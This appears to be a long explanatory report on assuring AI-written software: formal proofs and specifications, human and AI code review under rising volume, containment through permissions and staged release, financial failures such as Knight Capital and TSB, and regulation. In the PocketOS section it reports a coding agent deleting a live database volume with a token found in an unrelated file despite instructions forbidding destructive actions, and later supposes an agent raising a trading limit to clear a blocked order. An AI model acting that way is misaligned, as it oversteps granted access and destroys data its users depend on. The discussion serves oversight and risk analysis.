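Defenders of formal verification reply that a specification is much shorter than the program. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) contrasts reading 5,000 lines of AI-written code with reading a 25-line specification. How much reading this avoids depends heavily on the program. The limiter's three rules take about as much effort to understand as its five lines of code. For a complicated program with a simple purpose, such as a fast sorting routine, the specification can be far shorter than the code.

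The Signal proof rests on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor description. That is far less than the 6.5 million lines of proof, but still a lot for people to review. Much of it should be reusable, since other programs run on the same processors. SafeJIT, for instance, used parts of the xv6 project. Even so, Chaudhuri and colleagues say most of their effort went into specifications, not proofs.

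Developers can also test a specification by looking for an obviously bad program that satisfies it, such as a dose limiter that always returns zero. Or they can put known bugs into the code and see whether the proof fails, as DeepMind did with Signal. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was impossible to meet or that the reference code violated it, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method cannot reveal a missing rule, though, because code can still meet a specification that lacks the rule.

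So far, AI has been worse at writing specifications than at proving them. *VeriBench* (2026) compared the theorems that agents wrote about programs with the intended ones. None of the three systems it describes, including Codex and Claude Code, scored above 0.105 for equivalence, where 1 would be a complete match. The paper concludes that stating the theorem is at least as severe a bottleneck as proving it. The exact scores are uncertain because they came from an AI judge that had not been calibrated against people. A theorem can also be useful without being equivalent to the intended one. Newer models may do better, but their record on proofs doesn't guarantee it, because no kernel can check whether a specification captures what people want.

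Kleppmann thinks AI can help by translating between formal specifications and ordinary language, and that the risk of mistranslation is manageable. That seems reasonable if the people who know what the software is for read the translation. Having an AI derive the specification from the code is riskier, because the AI may record the code's mistakes as requirements.

Such specifications can still help find bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny used a couple of short prompts to have Opus 5.5 write a formal version of one of Anthropic's software packages, which led to 16 proposed fixes. They stress that finding bugs this way doesn't show whether the code is correct. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but the distinction holds regardless.

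### Which critical functions suit proof

Proof works best where engineers can state the required behaviour precisely and expect it to stay the same. Good candidates include a program that keeps a machine's doors locked while the machine is moving, one that compares readings from three sensors, and the parts of an operating system that isolate programs from each other. Encryption is also a good candidate, provided the mathematical assumptions behind it are sound.

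Proof works less well when the hard part is deciding what the software should do. A proof can show that flight software waits for 50 good readings before returning to its main airspeed sensor, but not that 50 is the right number. Proof is similarly limited for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, or for judging whether a nurse will understand a warning on a screen. Engineers can sometimes prove that part of such a system behaves correctly, for example that a car brakes whenever its software reports a pedestrian ahead.

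A company might therefore put a small proved program around a larger one that can't be proved. The dose limiter, for example, caps the damage from any mistake in the main program, including mistakes nobody anticipated. But a limit low enough to prevent every overdose may be too low to treat a sick patient. The small program can enforce a safe boundary only if one exists and engineers know where it is.

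Proof has a particular advantage for software that changes often. If an agent revises a brake controller every week, no version is driven much before it is replaced, but a new proof can cover each version before release. Keeping proofs up to date used to take a lot of work. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a seven-year-old proof that no longer passed in the latest version of the proving tool, although the code had not changed. Repairing it would have taken several days, so Ochem, who works for a company that sells such tools, gave the job to an AI agent.

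In aviation, DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C published in 2011, already lets a company use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. The company must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, show that its method never accepts a false claim, and justify every assumption. If it proves properties of the source code and wants the proofs to count for the finished machine code, it must also show that the compiler preserved those properties.

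DO-333 treats structural coverage differently because a proof doesn't run the code. Where proof replaces the tests, the company must instead show that it has fully verified each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended behaviour. For example, proving that the dose limiter follows its three rules would not be enough if it also needed a fourth.

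Qualifying a language model is difficult, but under DO-333 a company could instead qualify the proof checker, an ordinary program whose source code engineers can inspect. The AI that wrote the code and the proof could remain unqualified. People would still have to approve the requirements and assumptions, and some tests on the actual aircraft computer would be needed. Similarly, Apple believes the strongest assurance for its own verified cryptography comes from combining proof with conventional methods, according to Greg Otto of CyberScoop.

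## Can human review catch what coding agents get wrong?

Most software has not been proven correct, so the usual safeguard against an agent's mistakes is a person who reads the code before release. Developers at software companies reviewed each other's pull requests long before AI. Review needs no formal specification, and a reviewer may notice a problem that nobody thought to test for. Standards for the most critical software require independent code review.

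A good review takes time, an understanding of the surrounding code, and judgement that is independent of the author's explanation. Suppose an agent writes the backup-sensor program and explains that it returns to the main sensor promptly. A reviewer who compares the code with this explanation will find that they match. She will catch the problem only if she considers whether an aircraft should trust a sensor again after one good reading.

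Reviewers of AI-written code may also have nobody to ask about it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. Of these, 29.3% said unclear ownership was a reason to pause a review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a change written by a person.

### Forty changes instead of ten

In TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, the head of product at Gearset, which sells tools for releasing software, imagines a team that normally has ten changes to review and suddenly has forty. Suppose the team can review only ten a day, at 40 minutes each. Assume also that one change in five has a serious defect and that a 40-minute review finds it 80% of the time. Of the forty changes, eight would have a serious defect.

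The team could keep reviewing ten changes a day, but after four weeks the backlog would be 600 changes, or 60 working days of review. It could spend ten minutes on each change, but if every minute of reading is equally likely to reveal the defect, a ten-minute review finds it only 33% of the time. Or it could release thirty changes a day unread.

| What the team does | Defective changes released per day |
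|---|---|
| Reviews ten properly and delays thirty | 0.4 |
| Reviews all forty for ten minutes each | 5.4 |
| Reviews a random ten properly and releases thirty unread | 6.4 |
| Reviews the riskiest ten, which include six of the eight defective ones, and releases thirty unread | 3.2 |

Reviewing ten selected changes closely works better than skimming all of them, as long as the ten include at least four of the eight defective changes. The real advantage is probably larger, because a reviewer spends the first few minutes working out what a change does and finds few defects in that time.

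*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

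The company turned mostly to AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19% of changes to about 84%. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total number of changes had also tripled, roughly nine times as many now went in without human review.

The volume of changes mattered much more than the extra effort each one took to review. AI-written changes spent about 20% longer in review than the same developer's other changes of similar size. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code, though He and colleagues found no such increase. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 38% of developers said AI-generated code took more effort to review than a colleague's, according to TechRadar.

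Another survey found that agents had moved the bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey, but Undo, a debugging company, paid for it and benefits from the conclusion.

The cut in human review did no obvious damage at the company He and colleagues studied, where the share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly. This counts against the view that ordinary software needs human review to keep working. The AI reviewers may have caught the same defects, or people may never have caught many. But engineers only undo a change after someone notices a problem, so this measure misses hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company's product helps businesses support their customers, and most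 of its failures would be inconvenient rather than dangerous.

### How many defects do reviewers find?

There is little direct evidence on whether people find fewer defects in AI-written code than in human-written code. The largest recent experiment tested a narrower question. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers whether to accept short code revisions, some of which were wrong. They varied the complexity of the code and whether the label named a person or an AI as the author. According to Rahman and colleagues, the label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex.

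In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% of practitioners said they required more evidence before approving a change if an AI had written it. If they still had doubts about a change, 43.9% said they would block it if it was written by an AI, compared with 19.4% if it was written by a person. These practitioners may really be stricter with whole pull requests than the developers in the experiment were with short revisions, but people also tend to overstate their own care in surveys.

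Review records show little extra caution with AI-written code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared AI-written and human-written pull requests in the same repositories. Among AI-written pull requests with a recorded review, 57.6% had comments only from AI agents and 8.1% had comments only from people, compared with 25.2% of the human-written ones that had comments only from people. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting, so these figures may understate human attention.

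AI-written changes may not be much buggier than human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs, and found mostly insignificant differences between agents and people. The agents' bug rate also fell over time, though part of the fall may be because people had less time to find bugs in the newest code. If the rates are similar, the main new difficulty for reviewers is the amount of code.

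AI reviewers can take on some of that work. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best review agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging a change and 64.2% of the bugs they found only afterwards. The test counted only the agent's top five comments on each change, so the agent could not succeed by flagging everything.

The second figure is more impressive because those bugs had already got past the projects' own checks. Suppose people find 60 of every 100 known bugs before merging. The agent alone would find about 73, and people and the agent together about 86. On these figures, people would outperform the agent only if they found more than about 76. However, the test leaves out bugs that nobody has found, and an AI reviewer may overlook the same problems as an AI author. The agents also did worse on large changes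 that mixed several kinds of work, where a tired human reviewer most needs help.

### When reviewers rely on the AI too much

A person working with an AI reviewer may find fewer problems than the two would find separately. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on automation that distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. Omission is probably the greater danger in code review, because a reviewer can check the AI's comments but nothing prompts her to look at code it did not comment on.

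*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed code, either unaided or starting from a review by ChatGPT. The AI's review did not help them find more of the serious problems. It also saved no time, because they had to interpret its comments and check them against the code. AI reviews have improved greatly since 2024, so a newer test might well show a benefit. But a better tool can also make reviewers more likely to overlook the problems it misses, because they have less reason to search for themselves if it seldom misses anything.

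Fluent explanations may add to the problem. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that developers may accept an authoritative-looking description of a change without checking it, and that later stages of review may then build on the mistake. Research in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than doing the task alone. If so, an agent should give reviewers a test they can run, because checking a paragraph about why the code is safe may take as much work as checking the code.

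People also rely on AI less if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. A team could hide the agent's description of its change, and any AI review, until the reviewer has written down her own concerns. This takes time, so it is more practical for a team that reviews a few risky changes than for one that skims many.

### Two failures that began outside the code

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week. One of them kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone had deleted the phrase before the meeting the document was written for. According to the Financial Times, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage,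 Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*, the document also said safeguards for generative AI tools were not yet fully established. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says only one incident involved AI and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it does not require senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. But according to Roytburg, a senior vice president had written to staff about adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the store. The title of Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a wider response.

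Amazon also says that incident's cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems let one engineer's error have a broader effect than it should have. This reasonably explains why the damage spread, but not how the error began. The wiki was out of date, the AI gave bad advice, the engineer trusted it, and the release controls did not contain the result. If Amazon's account is right, closer reading of AI-written code would not have prevented any of the outages. Requiring a senior engineer's approval might have prevented one, but only if that engineer knew the wiki was wrong. The requirement would also send the whole review queue to the people with the least spare time.

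The second incident, which Marcus used as his example, is the data loss on 24 April at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. When its credentials didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the company's live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

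When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but deleting anything was a serious mistake. The agent's instructions also prohibited destructive actions unless the user asked for them.

Three further failures turned this mistake into a disaster. The token gave full access to the account, although PocketOS had created it only to manage web domains. Railway, the company that hosted the database, carried out deletions immediately when a program requested them, but gave people using its website 48 hours to cancel. The ordinary backups were in the same volume as the data, so PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old copy. A narrower token would have blocked the command, a delay would have let someone cancel it, and a recent backup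 elsewhere would have greatly reduced the loss.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, accepts much of this. Crane says every token had full access, but Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed and the company had not made the choice clear. Railway also kept emergency backups at another site. Its chief executive restored the data within 30 minutes of contacting Crane, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway now applies the same 48-hour delay to deletion requests from programs as to those from people.

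The missing delay was dangerous whoever sent the command. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost*, another customer asks for help recovering data lost on 13 April, and an employee replies that deletions requested by a program are immediate and permanent. Marcus thinks blaming users for such losses is "half right". He argues that users should keep separate backups, but that AI companies are encouraging people to work without the engineers who would know to do so.

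### Containing errors instead of finding them

Both incidents support the common argument that companies don't need to read every line of code if they can limit the damage from a bad one. Gearset's head of product argues in TechRadar that companies have to expand controls on agents without adding staff at the same rate. Abdelwahab advises making destructive actions slow and recovery fast.

The usual methods are limited permissions, staged release and rollback. An agent with limited permissions can change only what its task requires. In a staged release, a few customers get the new version first, and the company watches for trouble before giving it to everyone else. Rollback restores the old version.

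Suppose an online shop takes 100,000 orders an hour, of which 1% normally fail, and a new version makes another 5% fail. If everyone gets it at once and the company needs an hour to notice, it loses 5,000 orders. If 1% of customers get it first, about 60 of their 1,000 orders fail instead of the usual 10. A monitoring program can easily detect that increase and restore the old version. The company then loses only about 50 orders, and most of those customers can try again.

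A fault that affects one order in 10,000 would probably go unnoticed in this trial. After full release, the shop would lose ten orders an hour until someone found the fault, which most shops could tolerate. Staged release therefore works best when serious faults appear quickly and rare ones do little harm. Even on a website, restoring the old version does not bring back deleted data or make leaked passwords secret again.

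An aircraft maker can also test new software on a few aircraft first, but it would learn much less. If 10 aircraft from a fleet of 1,000 run a new flight-control program and each flies ten hours a day, they accumulate 100 flight hours a day. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours would take nearly three years to appear, on average. If the fault were catastrophic, that rate would be 10,000 times the usual target, and the first sign of it might be a crash.

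Rollback is also harder in aircraft and implanted medical devices. Pilots cannot wait during a landing for a computer to reload the previous version of its program. They may be able to switch to a backup computer, but this helps only if the backup doesn't have the same fault. An implanted device such as a pacemaker has to keep working while engineers investigate, and the patient may be hours from a clinic. Restoring the old program cannot undo harm the new one has already done.

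Limited permissions carry over better, and the insulin pump's dose limiter is one example. An agent that writes pump software also doesn't need access to pumps that patients are using, so a manufacturer can easily rule out a repeat of what happened at PocketOS. The manufacturer still has to find the dangerous mistakes in the code before release. If it relies on human reviewers to find them, it can accept only as many changes as they can read properly, however fast the agent writes.

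## Why might financial software resist autonomous development?

A bug in financial software can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour, or cut customers off from their money, even though most of this software is not safety-critical. Financial systems differ in how soon an error shows and whether the company can undo it.

| System | A serious error | When the company finds out | Can it undo the error? |
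|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and ledgers | Pays salaries twice | Minutes to days | In its own ledger, yes; after the money has left, often not |
| Trading | Buys shares nobody ordered | Seconds to minutes | Usually only by selling them, perhaps at a loss |
| Credit and risk models | Lends to people who cannot repay | Months to years | Only for future loans |
| Customer applications | Locks people out of their accounts | Minutes to hours | Mostly, with compensation |

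Credit models have the slowest feedback. An agent can quickly check that its code calculates a score correctly, but a five-year loan may take years to go bad. If the model wrongly refuses an applicant, the bank never learns that she would have repaid.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost control of SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back to 2003.

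That year Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg had used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. If anything switched Power Peg on after that, it would keep sending orders indefinitely.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Knight had started the release five days early, adding a few servers at a time, but this probably could not have revealed the mistake because the exchange's programme did not begin until 1 August.

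From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. While searching for the cause, engineers made the failure worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which caused the flag to activate Power Peg on those too.

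In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could stop orders. Knight's monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not show the limits and lagged during heavy trading. If the positions built up evenly, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

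A reviewer who read only the new code could reasonably have approved it, since it worked on seven servers. The danger came from combining that code with a dormant function, a reused flag and an incomplete release. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the release could have prevented the loss.

### TSB's eight months

TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers, had a slower failure when it moved them to a new computer platform in April 2018. The data arrived successfully, according to the IET's *TSB fined £48m for major IT failures*, but technical faults immediately disrupted branch, telephone, online and mobile banking. TSB did not return to normal until December. Finextra's *TSB fined £48.6 million over operational resilience failures* puts the cost of repairs and compensation at £366 million.

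In 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, fined TSB a total of £48.65 million. They found that the bank had planned the migration inadequately (Retail Banker International) and had failed to manage the risks of relying on its main IT supplier. The following year the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2023). According to the Bank of England, he had not considered carefully enough whether to investigate further before assuring the board that the supplier was ready.

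People caused both failures, so neither is evidence that an AI would do better or worse. An agent might have compared all eight of Knight's servers, though a short script could have done that in 2012. It might also have reused the flag, as Knight's programmers did. Two famous disasters also can't show how often releases go wrong, because nobody investigates the thousands that go well.

These failures are better evidence of what a developer of financial software needs to know. Knight's new code worked and TSB's data arrived, yet the larger systems failed. An agent that sees only the code it is changing cannot judge whether a release is safe. It also needs to know what is running on every server, which old functions could still be activated, and whether outside suppliers are ready.

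### Why errors are costly

Some errors are costly because they send money to accounts the sender doesn't control. A bank can correct a wrong entry in its own ledger, but the recipient of an instant payment can spend or transfer the money before anyone notices the mistake. If a payroll program pays 10,000 people £2,500 twice, it sends out an extra £25 million. Most employees will probably return the money, but a criminal who found a way to trigger the same fault would keep it.

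Testing also provides weaker evidence when criminals are looking for faults, because a failure rate measured on ordinary customers is a poor guide to what happens under attack. Suppose a fault affects one payment in ten million, and a bank makes a million payments a day. In ordinary use, the fault appears about once every ten days and does little harm. But a thief who discovers which payment triggers it can send that payment as often as the bank allows.

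AI has made such attacks faster. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) describes attackers using leading models to turn a newly published security fix into a working attack within hours. AI agents then look for the same weakness at many organisations at once. Slow human review is therefore a security risk too, because a bank that takes weeks to approve each change may leave known holes open long enough for attackers to use them.

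Many banks also still run their main ledgers on programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959, and the people who wrote them have often retired. The reasons for a program's behavior are seldom clear from its code. For example, a program might round interest down to the penny on accounts opened before a merger because those customers' contracts require it. An agent translating the program into a modern language might mistake this special case for an error and remove it.

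Translation can also introduce errors. COBOL programs normally store money as exact decimal numbers, while many newer languages use binary fractions by default, which cannot represent £0.10 exactly. If a new program underpays each of ten million accounts by half a penny a month, customers lose £600,000 a year in total, but each loses only six pence and is unlikely to complain.

### Dependence on the same few models

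Financial companies could also make the same mistake at the same time if they rely on the same suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports on a survey of companies that the Bank ran with the FCA. The three largest suppliers of AI models accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships companies reported, and the three largest cloud providers for 79%, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Many companies considered their cloud suppliers critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving one.

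For software development, correlated failure in AI-written programs would be a greater danger than an outage at a model supplier. A bank whose coding agent stops working can still run the programs the agent has already written. If one bank's payments stop, its customers may be able to use an account elsewhere, but not if several banks have released code based on the same misunderstanding of a new payment rule. The 54% figure covers all uses of AI, so it only gives a rough idea of how likely such a shared failure is.

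On 10 July the UK brought companies outside finance under financial supervision for the first time, designating the cloud providers Amazon's AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle as critical third parties. techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* suggests that developers of leading AI models could eventually be designated too.

### What supervisors require

Financial regulators have no close equivalent of DO-178C. Most of their rules concern the service, the statistical model or the person in charge, so they apply unevenly to AI-written code.

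| Rule | What it asks for | Does it apply to AI-written code? |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Automatic limits on orders, and a yearly certificate from the chief executive | Yes, to any code that sends orders |
| US model risk guidance | Testing and monitoring of statistical models | To a credit model, but not to a ledger |
| US examiners' framework for AI | Stronger controls on more consequential and autonomous AI | To the agent, depending on what it can do |
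| UK operational resilience rules | Disruption to important services within a limit the company sets | Yes |
| UK senior managers regime | Reasonable steps by a named executive | Yes |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Recorded, tested and approved changes to systems | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Detailed duties for high-risk AI | To AI that scores people's credit, but not to ordinary code an AI wrote |

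Knight broke the market access rule and paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under it (SEC, 2013). Because of a drafting error, the company's yearly certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying. The chief executive signed it without noticing the error, which shows that a signature is weak evidence of a check.

The biggest gap is in the US guidance on model risk, the danger that a faulty model leads a bank to lose money or make bad decisions. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other bank regulators, defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. It excludes software that only follows fixed rules, and it also excludes generative and agentic AI because these are new and changing fast. The guidance therefore covers neither a coding agent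 that writes a ledger program nor the program itself.

The guidance is also unenforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But regulators may still act against any unsafe practice, including releasing untested ledger code. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that AI tools outside the guidance remain subject to general expectations for managing risk.

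The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addressed part of the gap in November with a framework for its examiners that creates no new requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that examiners may consider how serious an error would be, whether the bank could reverse it and how much autonomy the AI has. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), the highest of four risk levels includes payment bots that act on their own, and the lowest includes internal tools that never handle customer data.

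A coding agent could belong at either end. If it drafts code for engineers to approve, it is much like any other internal tool. If it can release changes to the payment system, it has at least as much power as a payment bot, because it can change how the system handles every payment. The OCC also warns that a person who merely clicks "approve" provides no real oversight, which would count against a bank whose engineers skim forty changes a day.

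The UK puts more weight on individual responsibility. The PRA fined Abarca under the senior managers regime, which was introduced for banks in 2016. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that in October the FCA said it expected senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems. An executive who let an agent release code that nobody had read would have to show that it was reasonable to rely on tests, limits and monitoring. It might well be, but few executives would want to be the first to argue that to a regulator.

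UK banks must also follow SS1/23, the PRA's statement on model risk, which has been in force since May 2024, according to Addleshaw Goddard. Several companies told the Bank of England in late 2025 that their usual way of validating models would not be sustainable as agents spread, because it depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that the companies wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. These methods would also suit code that nobody has read.

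The FCA plans to extend its incident reporting to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). These reports could eventually provide the figures that Narayanan and Kapoor say are missing. But companies may disagree about whether a fault in AI-written code counts as an AI failure, as Amazon and the Financial Times did about Amazon's outages.

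In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. A company must be able to show that it controlled changes to its software, although the law does not require a person to read every line. The AI Act goes further for certain uses. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Financial Services* (2025) contrasts the Act's prescriptive duties for high-risk systems with Britain's reliance on broad principles.

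### How much autonomy banks allow

In the Bank of England's survey, 80% of companies said they had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. Legal 500 notes that the detailed findings come from 105 companies, so 2% is about two of them. Most agents recommend an action, and a person decides whether to take it. Lewis Silkin reports that companies are willing to use agents to help with coding but reluctant to let them make payments, execute trades or approve outcomes for customers. Fewer than 10% expected agents to do any of these things, even counting planned deployments.

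Companies treat letting an AI agent write payment software as less risky than letting it make a payment. That makes sense while engineers still check the code. Without that check, writing the software is probably riskier, because a bug can repeat the same error for every customer, while a single bad payment loses only that payment.

The survey also found that companies commonly required human approval and a review before release, but continuous monitoring after deployment was much less common. A bank that wants agents to release code unsupervised would need stronger controls after deployment than before it, because it would give up the approval step and rely on monitoring to catch what the tests missed.

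### Where finance could accept autonomy before aviation

Money is easier to check than most things software handles. In double-entry bookkeeping, a program records every transfer twice, once as a debit and once as a credit, and the two totals must be equal. If an agent's new code loses a penny, the totals no longer match, which a program can detect at once. This check misses a payment of the right amount to the wrong recipient, because the books still balance. Comparing records with the receiving bank's would show that the money arrived, but not that the customer meant to send it there.

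Banks can also replay old transactions, which gives an agent a good way to check its work when modernising COBOL. The bank runs a year of recorded transactions through the old and new programs and compares every balance. At a million transactions a day, that is 365 million comparisons. If none differs, then by the same arithmetic as for failure-free hours, the bank can be 95% confident that the programs disagree on fewer than about one transaction in 120 million. That is about one every four months, which a bank could find and correct by hand.

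The replay would catch the lost half-pennies and the missing merger rule if the year's records included such accounts. The agent could try again after each mismatch, as it does with a proof checker, and nobody would need to have documented the rule.

However, a replay shows only that the new program behaves like the old one, including its mistakes. It cannot test how the program handles a product the bank has never sold, an attack nobody has tried or a date not in the records. It may also miss capacity problems. TSB's data migrated successfully, so comparing balances might have found nothing wrong on the morning the platform failed.

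Trading suits autonomy for a different reason: a company can usually stop trading. If Knight had connected a $100 million position limit to its order system, the limit would have halted trading after about 41 seconds, given the average rate at which positions grew. Assuming losses were proportional to position size, Knight would have lost about $7 million instead of $460 million. The limit would have worked without anyone knowing about Power Peg, and it would work equally well against an agent's mistake.

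Stopping is much less useful for payments. A bank that halts its payment system to contain an error also stops wages and rent, which is roughly what happened to TSB's customers by accident. The bank could instead hold only unusual payments, or delay large ones long enough to cancel them, but customers pay for instant transfers because they want the money to arrive immediately.

Financial losses are also easier to weigh against savings than deaths are. Suppose that letting agents release code unsupervised saves a bank £20 million a year but raises the annual chance of a £366 million failure by one percentage point. The extra risk costs £3.66 million a year on average, so the bank still gains about £16 million. No regulator would accept that reasoning for an airliner. It has limits in finance too, because the bank does not bear the whole cost when customers cannot pay their bills, and a smaller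 company may not survive a single failure.

Autonomy will therefore probably come first to internal reports, translations of old programs that the bank can test by replay, and trading programs that run within firm limits. Instant payments and credit decisions should take longer, because a bank cannot easily recall a payment or quickly learn that a credit decision was wrong. In trading, the company would have to prevent the agent from changing the limit or the program that enforces it. Otherwise an agent trying to fix a blocked order might raise the limit, much as the agent at PocketOS deleted a storage volume to fix a login problem.

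## What evidence would show where the boundary lies?

Banks are expected to accept autonomous trading software before autonomous payment software, but many recent predictions about AI's limits have proved wrong within months. In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who follows AI closely, told Epoch AI's podcast that the best models could solve problems at about the level of a school mathematics contest. He expected AI to solve none of the Millennium problems autonomously in the next ten years, and people and AI together to solve at most one. He gave the Riemann hypothesis a 15% chance of being solved in that time.

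Litt had bet that by 2030 AI would still be unable to write papers as good as the best few of 2025. By February he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). The unit distance result came in May, and proofs of two Millennium problems had followed by the end of November. thezvi reports that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035.

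Part of Litt's forecast may still hold because he wrote "autonomously." OpenAI had up to 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem, but its researchers carried key ideas from one group of agents to another, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026). Since Alpöge also steered the search for the Riemann proof, neither result was clearly autonomous.

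Litt was also wrong about the order of events, which is more informative than a wrong date. He thought the main obstacle in mathematics, as in other fields, was that models could not do tasks that take people months. He expected good mathematical research once models could do software tasks of that length. The mathematical research came first, when METR's highest estimate of the length of software tasks models could do was still about 17 hours. Ease of checking explains this order better than task length does, although AI companies' heavy spending on mathematics may have contributed.

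For software, Ajeya Cotra predicted on 14 January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. By 5 March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who now works at METR, raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). If horizons have kept doubling at METR's estimated pace since it tested Mythos Preview in April, the best models' horizons are now about 60 hours, so her first forecast was probably too low and her second may be too high.

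Predictions of rapid progress have failed too. *How much has discovery accelerated?* quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who in August expected 99% of current mathematical questions to be solved by the end of 2026. OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried that autumn. Many people had also hoped that models would learn to act on their own as a by-product of better reasoning. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2026) says this did not happen, and that any gains in autonomy would come from training specifically on autonomous tasks.

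Other forecasts can soon be checked. Amodei's six-to-twelve-month range ends in January. Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* rated about 6% likely.

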